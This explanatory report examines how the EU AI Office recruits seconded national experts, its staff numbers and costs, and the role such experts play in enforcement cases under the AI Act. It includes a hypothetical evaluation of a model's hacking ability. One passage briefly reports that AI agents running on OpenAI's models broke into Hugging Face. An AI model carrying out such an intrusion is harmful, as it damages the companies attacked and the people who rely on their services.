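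An AI company such as Mistral or OpenAI could not lend the AI Office an engineer under the ordinary rules. The Commissioner would have to make an exception, a permanent representation would have to forward the application, and the company would have to confirm that it knew of no reason why the engineer should not perform the duties. It is hard to see how a company could honestly confirm that if the duties included supervising its own models or those of its competitors.

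A company that remains the engineer's employer also cannot avoid the employer test by first lending the engineer to a ministry. The test, the 12-month rule and the duty to pay the salary all apply to the home employer. Together, these rules would prevent a repeat of the case in which a German ministry sent a private firm's employee to Brussels.

The test does not apply to a candidate's earlier employers. An engineer who left an AI company for a ministry could be eligible for secondment a year later, even if she had spent her whole previous career in industry. A professor who also advises an AI company could be eligible through his university, but he would need the Commission's authorisation to keep advising the company during the secondment. The Commission can also hire people from AI companies directly, without applying the employer test.

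## How far did secondment staff the AI Office?

The Commission does not appear to have published how many employers have lent an expert to the AI Office. The headcounts it has given to Parliament and the press do not separate seconded national experts (SNEs) from its own employees. In May 2024 it asked the member states for 20 SNEs. If all 20 had come, they would have made up about 14% of a staff of 140. One person publicly describes himself as an SNE in the Office.

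### The call for 20 experts

In a letter to the permanent representations on 14 May 2024, Charalambous (2024) asked for:

- six technology specialists
- seven legal officers
- seven policy specialists for digital policy and regulation

All 20 posts came with allowances. The secondments were initially for one year and could be extended up to four. Governments had ten weeks, until 25 July, to send in applications, and candidates had to state which of the three profiles they were applying for.

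The Commission made this request before it announced the Office's internal structure on 29 May and before the AI Act entered into force on 1 August. Its notice for the policy specialists, available on the Italian foreign ministry's website, names the Office as a whole rather than one of its units. So does its *Stellenausschreibung für abgeordnete(r) nationale(r) Sachverständige(r)*, the German version of the notice for legal officers. Both give Kilian Gross of unit A2 as the contact and offer a year in Brussels from the third quarter of 2024.

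That starting date was optimistic. The last permitted starting day in the third quarter was 16 September, 53 days after the deadline. In that time, which included all of August, the Commission had to choose the experts and complete the formalities with their governments and employers. Many of those selected probably started in the last months of 2024 or later.

The Commission wanted policy specialists with proven experience of EU digital and AI policy who could turn research into workable proposals. They also needed experience of international cooperation on technology or of innovation policy, but not a technical background. A background in economic analysis or market surveillance was an advantage. A ministry official who had helped negotiate the AI Act for her government would have fitted the description well.

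The work on offer to policy specialists included drafting guidelines, contributing to codes of practice, setting up the Office's internal procedures and digital workflows, following the market for general-purpose models, and working in the case teams that investigate companies.

The usual conditions on employers applied, and the posts were open to candidates from the member states but not from Norway or the other EFTA countries. With 20 posts for 27 member states, at least seven governments would have had no expert in the Office through this call.

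### Secondments before and after the call

In 2022, before the AI Office existed, the European Commission advertised one two-year SNE post in Unit A2, starting in early 2023. The expert was to help coordinate the member states' AI strategies, follow policy in two or three countries, oversee studies by outside contractors and work on a programme to encourage public authorities to use AI. Candidates needed a background in business administration, economics or engineering, and at least two years' experience with digital strategies.

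None of this work involved supervising companies. But the four-year limit would have let someone who took the post at the start of 2023 stay until early 2027. Any such expert could have become part of the AI Office when the Commission formed it from the existing department. They would have been in addition to the 20 requested in 2024.

The later post 469249 was in unit A4, which deals with AI innovation and policy coordination. The expert would help carry out the Apply AI strategy, the Commission's plan to get more industries and public services to use AI. Other tasks included preparing meetings of the AI Board, where the member states coordinate how they apply the Act, and managing a few EU-funded projects that support the use of AI. The expert would often deal with governments as a contact point for the member states, but the job description includes no enforcement work.

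The European Commission first set a deadline of 25 November 2025 for this post and planned for the expert to start in the first quarter of 2026. On 12 December, it advertised the post again with the same duties. The new deadline was 25 February 2026, and the start date moved to the second quarter.

Seventeen days would hardly have been enough to check, interview and reject a full set of candidates. Most likely, the Commission had received few suitable applications, although a chosen candidate may have withdrawn, or the Commission may have restarted the procedure for an administrative reason. Counting the notices would give two SNEs in unit A4, when there was at most one.

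The two notices are easy to match because they carry the same post number. The 2024 notices for policy specialists and legal officers have no number, so it is harder to tell whether the Commission advertised any of those posts again.

### How the staff grew

| Date | Staff in the Office | Plan at the time |
|---|---:|---|
| Early 2024 | Not yet open | About 100 |
| Mid-2024 | About 60 | 140 by the end of 2025 |
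| May 2025 | 100 | 140 by the end of 2025 |
| September 2025 | More than 125 | 35 more by the end of 2025 |
| Spring 2026 | More than 140 | Not stated |

The first staffing plan appears in the minutes of a meeting between the Commission and national diplomats. Kroet's *Commission’s staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals* reports that the Commission wanted to attract 80 people from elsewhere and transfer 20 from its own departments. It planned to fund the Office by moving money within the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for technology projects. Several governments, including Denmark, Finland and Sweden, asked for details and wanted to be sure that the Office would have enough staff. Three and a half months later, the Commission asked the member states to lend it staff.

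By late May 2024, the Office's staffing target had grown to more than 140. The Future of Life Institute explained that 60 of the 140 already worked for the Commission, which hoped to fill the other 80 positions by the end of 2025. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024), published on 29 May, presented the target as the number of staff the Office would have when it began work on 16 June.

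If the Commission counted the 20 SNEs among those 80, it planned to get a quarter of the people it still needed through secondment, and the call would have mattered more to the Office's early growth than a 14% share suggests. But the Commission may have counted only its own employees, in which case the SNEs would have been in addition to the 80.

Recruitment took most of the following two years. In May 2025 Kroet put the staff at 100, 40 short of the target. In September Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported more than 125, with another 35 due by the end of the year, which would have brought the total to at least 160.

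The spring 2026 figure of "more than 140" comes from Executive Vice-President Virkkunen's reply to Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament. As Pisonero Hernández reported, Müller had asked how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. He was reacting to news about Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. The figure suggests that the Office had met its original target but may still have been short of 160.

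Transformer also reported that the Commission had recruited 27 technology specialists for the Office in two rounds, in March and July 2024, but did not specify their type of contract. The call for SNEs closed in July, so some of the specialists may have been seconded experts, but the call offered only six technology posts. Even if the Commission filled all six and counted them among the 27, the other 21 came by another route.

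### Figures that seem to conflict

Several other staff numbers have appeared in public since 2025. Most of them count something other than the staff of about 140, and some look incompatible with that figure.

The Commission was aiming for 202 full-time equivalents by the end of 2025 to work on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, not in the AI Office. A full-time equivalent is one full-time job, or several part-time jobs that add up to one. Virkkunen (2025) gave the figure to Parliament on 27 June 2025 in *Answer for question E-001868/25*, replying to a question from Steger and Khan (2025), *DSA recruitment drive setting the stage for a powerful Brussels censorship machine*. Two months earlier, Kroet had reported that 127 people worked on the law and that the Commission wanted 200 by the end of the year.

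The two teams are easy to confuse because DG CONNECT is responsible for both laws and was recruiting for both at once. A similar number has come up in the debate about the AI Office. According to Transformer, the German MEP Axel Voss argued that the units for compliance and AI safety should have at least 200 staff between them, far more than the Commission had proposed.

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) was written just before the Commission's powers over model providers took effect. Its summary gives 36 people as the size of the unit that evaluates models, though the headline suggests that they were the whole enforcement staff. The unit is most likely AI Safety, which had over 40 staff according to Virkkunen's reply a few months earlier. Some people may have left in the meantime, or the two counts may treat SNEs, trainees and absent staff differently.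 Either way, the figure excludes the lawyers and others in unit A2 who also work on enforcement.

**53 or 38 extra posts.** Both figures go back to the Commission's plan for the Digital Omnibus, which gave the AI Office more systems to supervise. In the financial statement attached to its proposal, the European Commission estimated that this work would take 53 people:

| Kind of staff | Moved from other work | New | Total |
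|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Officials | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Contract agents and SNEs | 10 | 38 | 48 |
| Total | 15 | 38 | 53 |

On 6 November 2025, shortly before the proposal came out, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* that the Office planned to hire another 53 people. The total was right, but 15 of the 53 would be existing staff with new duties, leaving 38 new posts. Reports in the summer of 2026 also gave the number of added posts as 38.

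### Secondment in the Omnibus plan

The financial statement is more useful than the general headcounts because it lists SNEs separately from contract agents. Of the 48 posts for people other than officials, the Commission intended 43 for contract agents and five for SNEs. SNEs would fill about 9% of all 53 posts.

At least three of the five SNEs had to be newly recruited. The Commission expected to move ten people other than officials from existing work, and at most two of them could have been SNEs. Eight were contract agents: five with legal or procedural expertise, and three to run a "sandbox" in which companies can test AI systems under supervision. The other two would manage computer systems, and the statement does not specify their contracts.

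The Commission budgeted €4.858 million for the 48 posts in 2027, an average of about €101,000 per post. It did not give separate costs for SNEs and contract agents. It budgeted half as much for 2026 because it expected these staff to work only six months of that year.

The five planned SNE posts come from an estimate made in November 2025, before Parliament and the Council had agreed on the law. They left several sensitive kinds of AI system with national authorities, which may have changed how many people the Office needed. There is no public confirmation that the Commission advertised or filled the five posts.

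The plan suggests that the Commission expected to rely less on secondment than it had in 2024, when it asked for 20 SNEs and had about 80 positions to fill. For the Omnibus, it wanted 38 new people, at most five of them SNEs.

### Contract agents for the enforcement teams

In July 2026 the European Commission began looking for about 40 more contract agents to fill posts during 2027, mainly in the units for compliance and AI safety, according to its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). The number depends on the EU's 2027 budget and its long-term budget for 2028 to 2034, and the Commission reserved the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment.

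Two of the four profiles, technology specialist and legal officer, have the same titles as in the 2024 call for SNEs. The other two, operations specialist and paralegal, are for keeping track of contacts with AI companies, managing case files and watching deadlines. There is no separate profile for policy specialists. In 2024 the Office still had to help write guidance and procedures for a new law, but by 2027 it will need more people to handle cases.

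For the technology posts, the Commission was looking for people who could test models for dangerous capabilities, protect model files from theft, or study the effects of AI on society, as well as specialists in computer chips and forecasting. Legal officers needed a master's degree in law and two years of relevant experience, or a bachelor's degree and three years. This experience could come from working at a public authority or advising companies that have to comply with regulation.

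A lawyer at a firm that represents technology companies could therefore apply for one of these jobs, although the firm could not ordinarily second her. She would have to pass the EU's standard tests for contract agents. The contract agents of 2027 and the policy specialists of 2024 might both work in case teams, so you cannot tell from someone's type of contract how close they are to an investigation.

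The Commission was also hiring contract agents that summer. The European Commission's *Legal Officer in the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology* (2026) advertised a post in unit A2, with a deadline of 17 August. It was one of the closest equivalents to the seven SNE posts among jobs on the Commission's own payroll.

The 38 new posts in the Omnibus plan included between 33 and 35 for contract agents, most of whom could be among the 40 contract agents the Commission now wants to recruit. The Office would grow from 140 to about 180 staff if the two groups largely overlap, and to nearly 220 if they are entirely separate. It is unclear from the July notice which is correct.

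### How many SNEs came?

The clearest individual case is Luca Massarelli, who does technical work on the models the AI Office supervises. The European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile* describes him as a technology specialist and SNE in the Office who works on general-purpose models, mainly on cybersecurity. He has a background in academic research and national cyber defence, but the profile does not name the employer that lent him.

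The second case, Sabrina Küspert, is less certain. The Bennett School's *Sabrina Küspert* describes her as a policy officer in the AI Office who earlier negotiated the AI Act for the Commission as a "Seconded Policy Expert". The biography does not specify whether she was an SNE under the SNE Decision or who seconded her. It places the secondment before her present job, so on this evidence she does not count as an SNE in the Office.

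Other staff were not seconded. Transformer listed Simon Möller, who joined the AI Safety unit from Google, among the early recruits. Given the rules on which employers can second staff, he almost certainly came as a Commission employee.

One confirmed SNE is a minimum, since most seconded experts have no reason to appear on a conference website. The notices give a rough maximum. If the Commission had filled all 20 posts from 2024, the post in unit A4 and the one from 2022, and nobody had left, the Office would have had 22 SNEs in the spring of 2026, about 16% of 140 staff. Vacancies advertised elsewhere could raise the figure, but it would be lower if posts went unfilled or experts left.

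The result depends mostly on how many of the 20 posts the Commission filled:

| Posts filled from the 2024 call | Share of 140 staff |
|---:|---:|
| 5 | 3.6% |
| 10 | 7.1% |
| 15 | 10.7% |
| 20 | 14.3% |

Five SNEs would put the Office close to the Commission average of about one SNE for every 31 employees. Fourteen would match the 10% share that the European Court of Auditors found in sensitive areas of some other departments. Neither comparison is a reason to prefer one row of the table. The Office needed rare expertise quickly, which would make a large number of SNEs more likely, but the trouble with post 469249 suggests that secondments can be hard to fill.

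It is also unclear whether the total of 140 includes SNEs. Virkkunen referred to people the Office "employs", and an SNE's employer is strictly speaking the home organisation. If she left SNEs out, 20 of them would make up 12.5% of a combined staff of 160. However, the Commission may well use the word for everyone who works in the Office. Its page on the AI Office gives the staff's professions but does not break them down by contract type.

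Even less is known about where the SNEs came from. The Council's figures on SNEs by nationality cover the Commission as a whole, so they cannot show whether France or Germany has more experts in the AI Office than Poland. Copies of the 2024 letter and notices on Spanish, Italian and German government websites show that those governments passed on the call, but not whether anyone from those countries applied or got a post.

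The number of seconded experts has probably also changed over time. An expert who started on 1 October 2024 would have finished the first year on 30 September 2025 and needed an extension to still be there when the Office's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. Even a full list of the experts who arrived in 2024 would therefore not show how many worked there by then.

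## Why borrow experts instead of hiring them?

By 2026 the Commission planned to expand the AI Office mainly with contract agents, although the Office had found hiring difficult from the start. Secondment eases some of those difficulties because it can give a national civil servant a higher income than a Commission contract would and lets her keep her permanent job. But few people who have built or tested the most advanced models are available through secondment, and it saves the EU budget little or no money compared with employing an average contract agent.

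### Why the AI Office struggled to hire

The Office could not match the pay at AI companies. In September 2025 Transformer found recent job notices with salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax. Technical staff at the leading companies can easily earn seven figures. Michael McNamara, an Irish MEP who worked on the AI Act, said the Office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, blamed rigid pay scales, which leave the Commission little room to offer more to someone from industry.

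Hiring also took several months. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said some candidates took other jobs while they waited. His institute campaigns for stricter AI safety rules and helps fund Transformer's publisher, but his account is consistent with the Office's slow growth.

The Commission normally hires only EU citizens, and few of them have the right expertise. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that many of the best move to the United States for higher pay or settle in European AI centres such as London and Paris.

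Transformer also described pressure to balance the 27 nationalities. Baneth doubted there was a fixed rule and suspected an unspoken political wish. The Commission's documents support him. *On the use of contract staff in 2023 and 2024* (European Commission, 2025) rules out quotas by nationality, and a 2025 Commission notice for an assistant in the AI Safety unit encouraged applications from 15 under-represented countries but reserved no posts for them.

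Two senior posts at the AI Office, head of the AI Safety unit and Lead Scientific Adviser, were still vacant in September 2025. The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* had criticized both vacancies when the Office was just over 100 days old. Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, had taken less than three months to hire people with a combined 50 years' experience at leading AI companies.

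The British institute then began to attract the Office's own staff, at least two of whom moved there in 2025, according to Transformer, although Friederike Grosse-Holz had moved from the institute to the Office. That is few for an office of more than 125 people, but the losses could hurt if both came from the small technical team.

The institute had around 250 staff by August 2025, about 90 of them technical. It can pay more than normal civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. It also started with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the AI Office. Higher salaries alone would therefore not have put the Office on equal terms with the institute.

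### What has changed since 2025

The Commission announced a Lead Scientific Adviser in 2026, more than a year after applications closed in December 2024. It is less clear when, or whether, the AI Safety unit got a permanent head.

The unit has grown, but the New York Times found in late September 2026 that limited staff and money had hampered enforcement of the Act (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

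The Commission does not appear to have relaxed its pay scales or the citizenship rule for the Office. It has started to recruit further ahead. In July 2026 it began looking for contract agents to fill posts that open during 2027. This could shorten the time posts stay vacant, but some candidates may wait a year or more for a job. Nobody appears to have published a newer count of departures to Britain.

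### What each route costs and pays

| | Contract agent | SNE with allowances |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost to the EU budget in 2026, without office costs | About €65,800 on average | About €65,900 to €78,200 |
| Income | Commission salary, plus allowances for those who qualify | Home salary plus subsistence allowances |
| EU selection test | Yes | No |
| Nationality | EU | EU, EFTA and some candidate countries, unless the notice is narrower |
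| First period | One year | Six months to two years |
| Usual limit | Six years | Four years |

The contract agent's cost is based on an EU staffing estimate, reproduced by Better Regulation, that averaged €62,000 from January 2023. With the estimate's assumed 2% annual increase from 2024, the cost for 2026 is about €65,800. Buildings and IT add €29,000 at 2023 prices, but an SNE also needs a desk and a computer.

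An SNE from Warsaw, whose allowances come to €72,440 a year, would therefore cost the EU budget about €6,600 more than the average contract agent. But that average includes drivers and secretaries. A lawyer or an AI specialist on a contract costs more than the average, so secondment and hiring probably cost about the same for the people the AI Office needs.

The saving is much larger compared with a temporary agent, at about €150,700 a year on the same assumptions. A cost-free SNE is the cheapest option, because the Commission pays only for the office and official trips.

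Secondment is still not cheap for the public as a whole. If the Warsaw ministry pays its official €40,000 a year, Polish and EU taxpayers together spend €112,440 on her.

She may also do better financially than a contract agent. The salaries in the Office's job notices ran from about €46,500 to €101,500, at the exchange rate Transformer used for the Office's budget. Her €112,440 is above that range, but the comparison is rough because she may have to keep a home in Warsaw, the tax rules differ, and some contract agents receive allowances for living abroad and for their families.

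Secondment can therefore ease the pay problem for people who already work in the public sector, but not for an engineer at an AI company, who would first have to work for an eligible employer for a year.

### Is secondment faster or more open?

The Commission's plans do not suggest that secondment is quick. On 14 January 2026 it advertised an SNE post in its budget department to start in the second quarter, and on 13 July it advertised one at Eurostat, its statistics department, to start in the fourth (European Commission). Both schedules allowed 11 to 22 weeks between the notice and the first day at work. Such plans can slip, as they did when the Commission had to repeat its notice for the post in unit A4 of the AI Office.

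An SNE avoids the EU selection test and nine-month probation required of contract agents. But the Commission has to deal with a permanent representation and a home employer, and either can cause delay.

Secondment did let the Office start recruiting some kinds of experts earlier. The May 2024 call for secondments already covered lawyers and policy specialists. In *Getting serious about AI rules*, the MEP Voss (2024) wrote that the Office's first hiring call for lawyers and policy staff came out only that December. Any SNEs who arrived in the autumn could have been at work before the Commission had collected applications for the contract jobs.

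The nationality rule for SNEs is looser than the one for contract agents, but this made no difference in 2024 because the Commission limited all 20 SNE posts to candidates from the member states. British and American specialists without an EU passport were ineligible both as SNEs and as contract agents.

The two routes do bring in different nationalities:

| Nationality | Share of Commission contract agents, end of 2023 | Share of Commission SNEs, end of 2024 |
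|---|---:|---:|
| Italian | 22.0% | 9.0% |
| Belgian | 15.7% | 1.3% |
| French | 13.0% | 14.2% |
| Polish | 4.0% | 2.2% |
| German | 3.8% | 13.9% |

The Commission's report on contract staff offers an explanation for the first column. A first contract normally lasts one year, so people who already live near the workplace are more likely to accept it. The report also cites salary levels. A German civil servant may be unwilling to resign for a one-year contract, but on secondment she keeps her job and her German salary.

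Secondment helps with national balance, though unevenly. Germany, Denmark and Poland, three of the 15 countries the Commission considers under-represented, supplied about 20% of its SNEs at the end of 2024. All 15 together supplied only slightly more of its contract agents (22%). But Poland's share was lower among SNEs than among contract agents. The SNE Decision also has its own rule on geographical balance, which could slow selection just as political pressure does in ordinary hiring.

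### What experts bring and how long it stays

SNE notices reach candidates mainly through ministries, which is a good way to find people who have inspected companies, drafted legal decisions or negotiated EU law. Few ministry staff have trained a frontier model (one of the most advanced AI models) or tested one for dangerous capabilities. Universities can lend researchers with special permission, but the Commission can also hire academics directly, and its salaries compare well with university salaries.

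Cybersecurity is a partial exception, because governments employ specialists to defend their own networks. Pisonero Hernández reported that cybersecurity is also a common background among the AI Safety unit's technical staff. Luca Massarelli, the one confirmed SNE in the Office, comes from this field. For a model such as Anthropic's Mythos, whose hacking ability worried MEPs, an expert from a national cyber defence agency could be as useful as someone from an AI company.

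Secondment could not have filled the two vacant senior posts, because the 2024 call was for specialists, lawyers and policy staff. An SNE's maximum stay is also normally two years shorter than a contract agent's.

If the Office had 20 SNEs and each stayed the full four years, it would have to replace five every year to keep the number steady. Each replacement would need time to learn the Office's methods and the history of its cases.

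Contract agents leave too, but some have a route to a longer career. According to the Commission's report, the most qualified group could move into posts as temporary agents or officials. SNEs can also apply for Commission jobs, but their employers expect them back.

The Commission has preferred permanent jobs in other cases where technical skills were scarce. Its plan for CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, has 34 permanent posts and 15 contract agents (reproduced in EU Monitor, 2023). The Commission changed the ratio between the two because senior cybersecurity professionals were hard to hire and retain. The AI Office has the same problem, and neither SNEs nor contract agents limited to six years solve it.

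When an SNE goes home, the EU may still benefit from her knowledge. A Polish official who joined her country's market surveillance authority would know how the AI Office assesses evidence and whom to call there. That knowledge is useful because the Commission and national authorities both enforce the AI Act.

### What the lender gains and pays

The Commission uses the knowledge experts gain on secondment to attract governments. In 2026 it advertised a cost-free post in its budget department as a "unique opportunity to gain valuable knowledge" of the EU budget and its funding programmes. The post offered no allowances, so that knowledge was a large part of what the lending government got in return.

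A government that lends someone to the AI Office can expect similar gains. Its official learns how the Commission interprets the AI Act, and meets company representatives and colleagues from other member states. In unit A4 she might also help prepare meetings of the AI Board, where her own government has a seat. All this can help a national authority do its job, whether or not the government also hopes to influence the Office.

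The Warsaw ministry keeps paying her salary while she is away. At €40,000 a year, it would spend €80,000 over two years on someone who did no work for it, and another €80,000 if it hired a replacement on the same pay. She might also find a job in Brussels and never come back.

A large ministry can spare one lawyer more easily than a new authority can spare one of its five AI specialists. Many member states were still setting up their authorities in 2026 and, like the Office, needed lawyers who know the Act and engineers who can examine an AI system.

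The Digital Omnibus eased this conflict a little by postponing the rules for high-risk systems. An expert who started a two-year secondment in spring 2026 would return in spring 2028, a few months after the first of these rules take effect in December 2027. She would be back for most of the enforcement, but her authority would have to prepare without her. That may be a reason to refuse a secondment, although governments do not appear to have explained publicly why they did or did not send experts.

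### Calls for a larger team

In December 2024 Voss counted about 85 people in the AI Office, of whom only around 30 worked on implementing the AI Act. Britain's AI institute had over 150 staff, although it had no law to enforce. Voss wanted the Office's compliance and AI safety units to have more than 200 staff by the end of 2025, to match the team for the Digital Services Act. In spring 2026 the whole Office was still well short of 200.

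Voss renewed his criticism in autumn 2026, after AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Uuk, he said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. He also thought the Commission's working methods were unsuited to such a fast-moving technology, a problem that more staff would not fix.

In an open letter, eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission to increase its staff to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item from September. The target seems to refer to the enforcement team, which AI Founders put at 36, because the whole Office already had close to 160 staff. The team would have to grow by about 31 people a year for four years to reach 160.

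The Commission does not appear to have answered the letter publicly. Its plan to recruit about 40 contract agents for 2027 would roughly match that pace for one year, but only if most of them joined this team and few of its current members left. Virkkunen came closest to defending the team's present size in her earlier reply to Parliament. Besides the staff's technical backgrounds, she cited support from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the Office's coming power to demand information and access to models.

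Another open letter, sent to EU leaders in November 2026, focused more on skills. The Future Society and two other organisations, joined by two MEPs and researchers including Stuart Russell, wanted the EU to be able to verify what AI companies report about their models, such as evaluation results and computing power used. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, explains that the strictest duties now depend on the companies' own declarations. Checking these declarations takes people who have run such evaluations themselves, and public employers have few such people to lend.

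The Commission is also reviewing its whole civil service. On 26 October 2026, an advisory group chaired by Catherine Day, a former Secretary-General of the Commission, published its recommendations. EconoTimes' *EU Advisers Urge Commission to Build AI Roles and Sandboxes* (2026) lists proposals for a Chief AI Officer, an AI officer in every department, and more training and internal moves for staff. They concern the Commission's own use of AI, and the article doesn't mention secondment or the AI Office's recruitment. The Commission's final recommendations are due by the end of 2026.

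## What may a seconded expert do in a case against an AI company?

An SNE in the AI Office may investigate an AI company, test its model and draft the decision that fines it. She may not sign that decision or negotiate with the company on her own (Article 6 of the SNE Decision).

### What Article 6 allows

Under the European Commission's *Rules on the secondment to the Commission of national experts* (2008, unofficial English version), SNEs assist officials and temporary agents. They may not take on middle or senior management duties, even while standing in for their immediate superior. An SNE could not, for example, run unit A2 while its head was ill. The ban may not cover leading a case team, since a team leader ranks below a head of unit, but an SNE could hardly direct the officials she is there to assist.

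An SNE may attend meetings outside the Commission as part of a delegation led by an official or temporary agent. She may go alone only as an observer or for information. The department's Director-General can make an exception for particular meetings, after making sure that there is no potential conflict of interest. She then gets written instructions on the position she must take. The Director-General may delegate this power within the department.

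Article 6 does not list contract agents among those who may lead a delegation. Read literally, it would prevent an SNE and a contract agent from visiting a company together unless an exception applied. This could matter from 2027, when the Commission wants contract agents to fill most of the new enforcement posts.

Even under an exception, an SNE may not act alone to commit the Commission to anything or to negotiate for it. She may take part in negotiations alongside officials, and she may represent the Commission in court as "co-agent" with an official.

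Under Article 6, only the Commission approves the results of an SNE's work and signs any official documents that follow from it. The preamble allows an SNE to exercise the Commission's responsibilities alone if the Director-General has specially empowered her in writing. But Article 6 provides for such empowerment only for meetings and missions, and the preamble cannot override the Article's rule on signatures.

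Apart from the rules on conflicts of interest, Article 6 does not limit what an SNE may read, test or write.

### The duties the AI Office advertised

The European Commission's 2024 notice for policy specialists offered SNEs a good deal of enforcement work. In teams with mixed expertise, and under a head of unit or team leader, they would "detect, investigate, and analyse potential infringements" of the AI Act. They might also:

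- ask companies for documents and information
- evaluate models
- request measures from companies
- contribute to joint investigations with member states
- carry out monitoring and checks

The first three correspond to the AI Office's main powers over model providers. An SNE who sent a company a formal demand in her own name would break Article 6. The notice also places the secondment under the SNE Decision, so it probably means that she would prepare the demand for someone else to sign.

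The specialists' work on guidelines and codes of practice can also affect later cases. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code of practice for GPAI models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission must take commitments made in such codes into account when it sets fines. An SNE who helped with the code in early 2025 could therefore affect a fine that the Commission imposes years after her secondment ends.

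The notice shows what the Commission planned. It does not appear to have published which of these tasks SNEs have carried out.

### A hypothetical case

Suppose a Dutch start-up builds a coding tool on a model from an American company with worldwide sales of €2 billion a year. The model is classified as having systemic risk. The start-up finds that the model can break into computer networks, and complains to the AI Office that the company never properly tested for this.

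An official leads the case team, which also includes two contract agents and two SNEs: a lawyer from a Warsaw ministry and an engineer from a national cyber defence agency. They would probably belong to the units for compliance and AI safety. Those two units had 71 staff between them shortly before August 2026, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

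| Step | Article of the AI Act | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring or alert | 89 and 90 | Monitor providers, and receive complaints and alerts |
| Request for information | 91 | Demand documents and answers |
| Evaluation | 92 | Test the model, or appoint outside experts to do so |
| Measures | 93 | Ask the provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
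| Preliminary findings and hearing | 101(2) | Set out its objections and consider the provider's reply |
| Fine | 101(1) | Fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out the detailed procedure for evaluations and fines. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The regulation lets the European Commission use its investigative powers before it opens proceedings for a fine. A case can end early, for example if the company fixes the problem.

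Both the Act and the regulation give these powers to "the Commission" and do not specify who signs the decisions. The Commission does not appear to have published which decisions the AI Office's managers may sign. Under Article 6, the person who signs cannot be an SNE.

### Monitoring or alert

A case can begin with a complaint like the start-up's or with a whistleblower's report about a provider. It can also begin when the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts that advises the Office, formally alerts the Office to a systemic risk (Future of Life Institute, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*).

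The Warsaw lawyer could check whether the complaint describes a breach of the Act, and the engineer could try to reproduce what the start-up found. They could then recommend whether to take the case further, but their head of unit or a more senior manager would normally decide.

The Office may first discuss the matter with the company informally. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes these "technical compliance dialogues" as the Commission's first tool of choice, with formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue is not enough. Both SNEs could attend with the official. If the engineer found the company's explanations satisfactory, the case might end there.

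An SNE's advice may have more influence at this stage than later, because few other people would check it. The company has no reason to challenge advice to drop the case. The procedural regulation gives the start-up a right to comment only if the Commission has opened proceedings after its complaint and is about to close them.

### Request for information

The team now wants the company's test reports. The lawyer could draft the request and the engineer could write the technical questions, but someone with authority to act for the Commission has to sign. The regulation requires documents sent digitally between the Commission and a company to carry a qualified electronic signature, which has the same legal effect in the EU as a handwritten one.

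The wording of the questions affects what the company has to disclose. If the team asked only for tests of the version on sale, the company could leave out a worrying result from an earlier version. A request for every test of cyber capabilities during development would include that result, but could produce thousands of pages for a small team to read.

The company can face a fine for failing to answer or for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Vague questions would make such a breach harder to prove. The official should notice a badly worded question, but may not realise that an important technical question is missing.

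### Evaluation of the model

If the documents do not settle the matter, the AI Office may evaluate the model. It must first consult the AI Board, so the Polish government could learn of the planned evaluation through its seat on the Board, even if the Warsaw lawyer told no one in Poland.

The Commission must adopt a decision that specifies the access it wants and the deadline. The engineer could draw up the list. Under the procedural regulation, the access may include:

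- the model's source code
- its weights, the numbers the model learned in training
- the infrastructure that hosts it
- the means to inspect and change the system's state while someone is using it

The Commission can ask for as much access as the company gives its own employees. It can also make the company switch off any logging that would reveal how the Office is testing the model.

The engineer could then run the tests. Suppose she gives the model one attempt at each of 50 simulated break-ins, and it succeeds at four. With ten attempts at each and better software tools, it might succeed at 20. Both results could be accurate, but the second would be much stronger evidence that the company underestimated the risk. A manager who has never tested a model would have to rely on her, or on a colleague with similar skills, to judge which test was more realistic.

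The Commission may also appoint independent outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It must examine their links with AI companies, including contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months, and the company under evaluation can object to the experts. The regulation does not apply these checks to the Commission's own team, including its SNEs. The safeguards for SNEs are the written confirmations before the secondment and the other conflict-of-interest rules in the SNE Decision.

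The AI Office is still working out how some evaluations should be done. It invited proposals on 27 November 2026, in the European Commission's *Call for participants*, for a January workshop on "embedded" evaluations, in which outsiders work inside an AI company for an extended period with access like an employee's. The workshop's questions include who should qualify as an evaluator and when a company may redact a report. An SNE who helped prepare the Office's position on these questions could affect many evaluations.

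### Request for measures

If the team concludes from the tests that the model poses a serious risk, the Commission could ask the company to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The company might instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

The Warsaw lawyer could draft the measures but could not negotiate the commitments alone. If the company offered to block certain prompts, the official would lead the talks, and the engineer could advise him on whether users would easily get around the block. The Commission could accept or reject the offer based on her advice, but someone acting for the Commission would still have to approve and sign the result.

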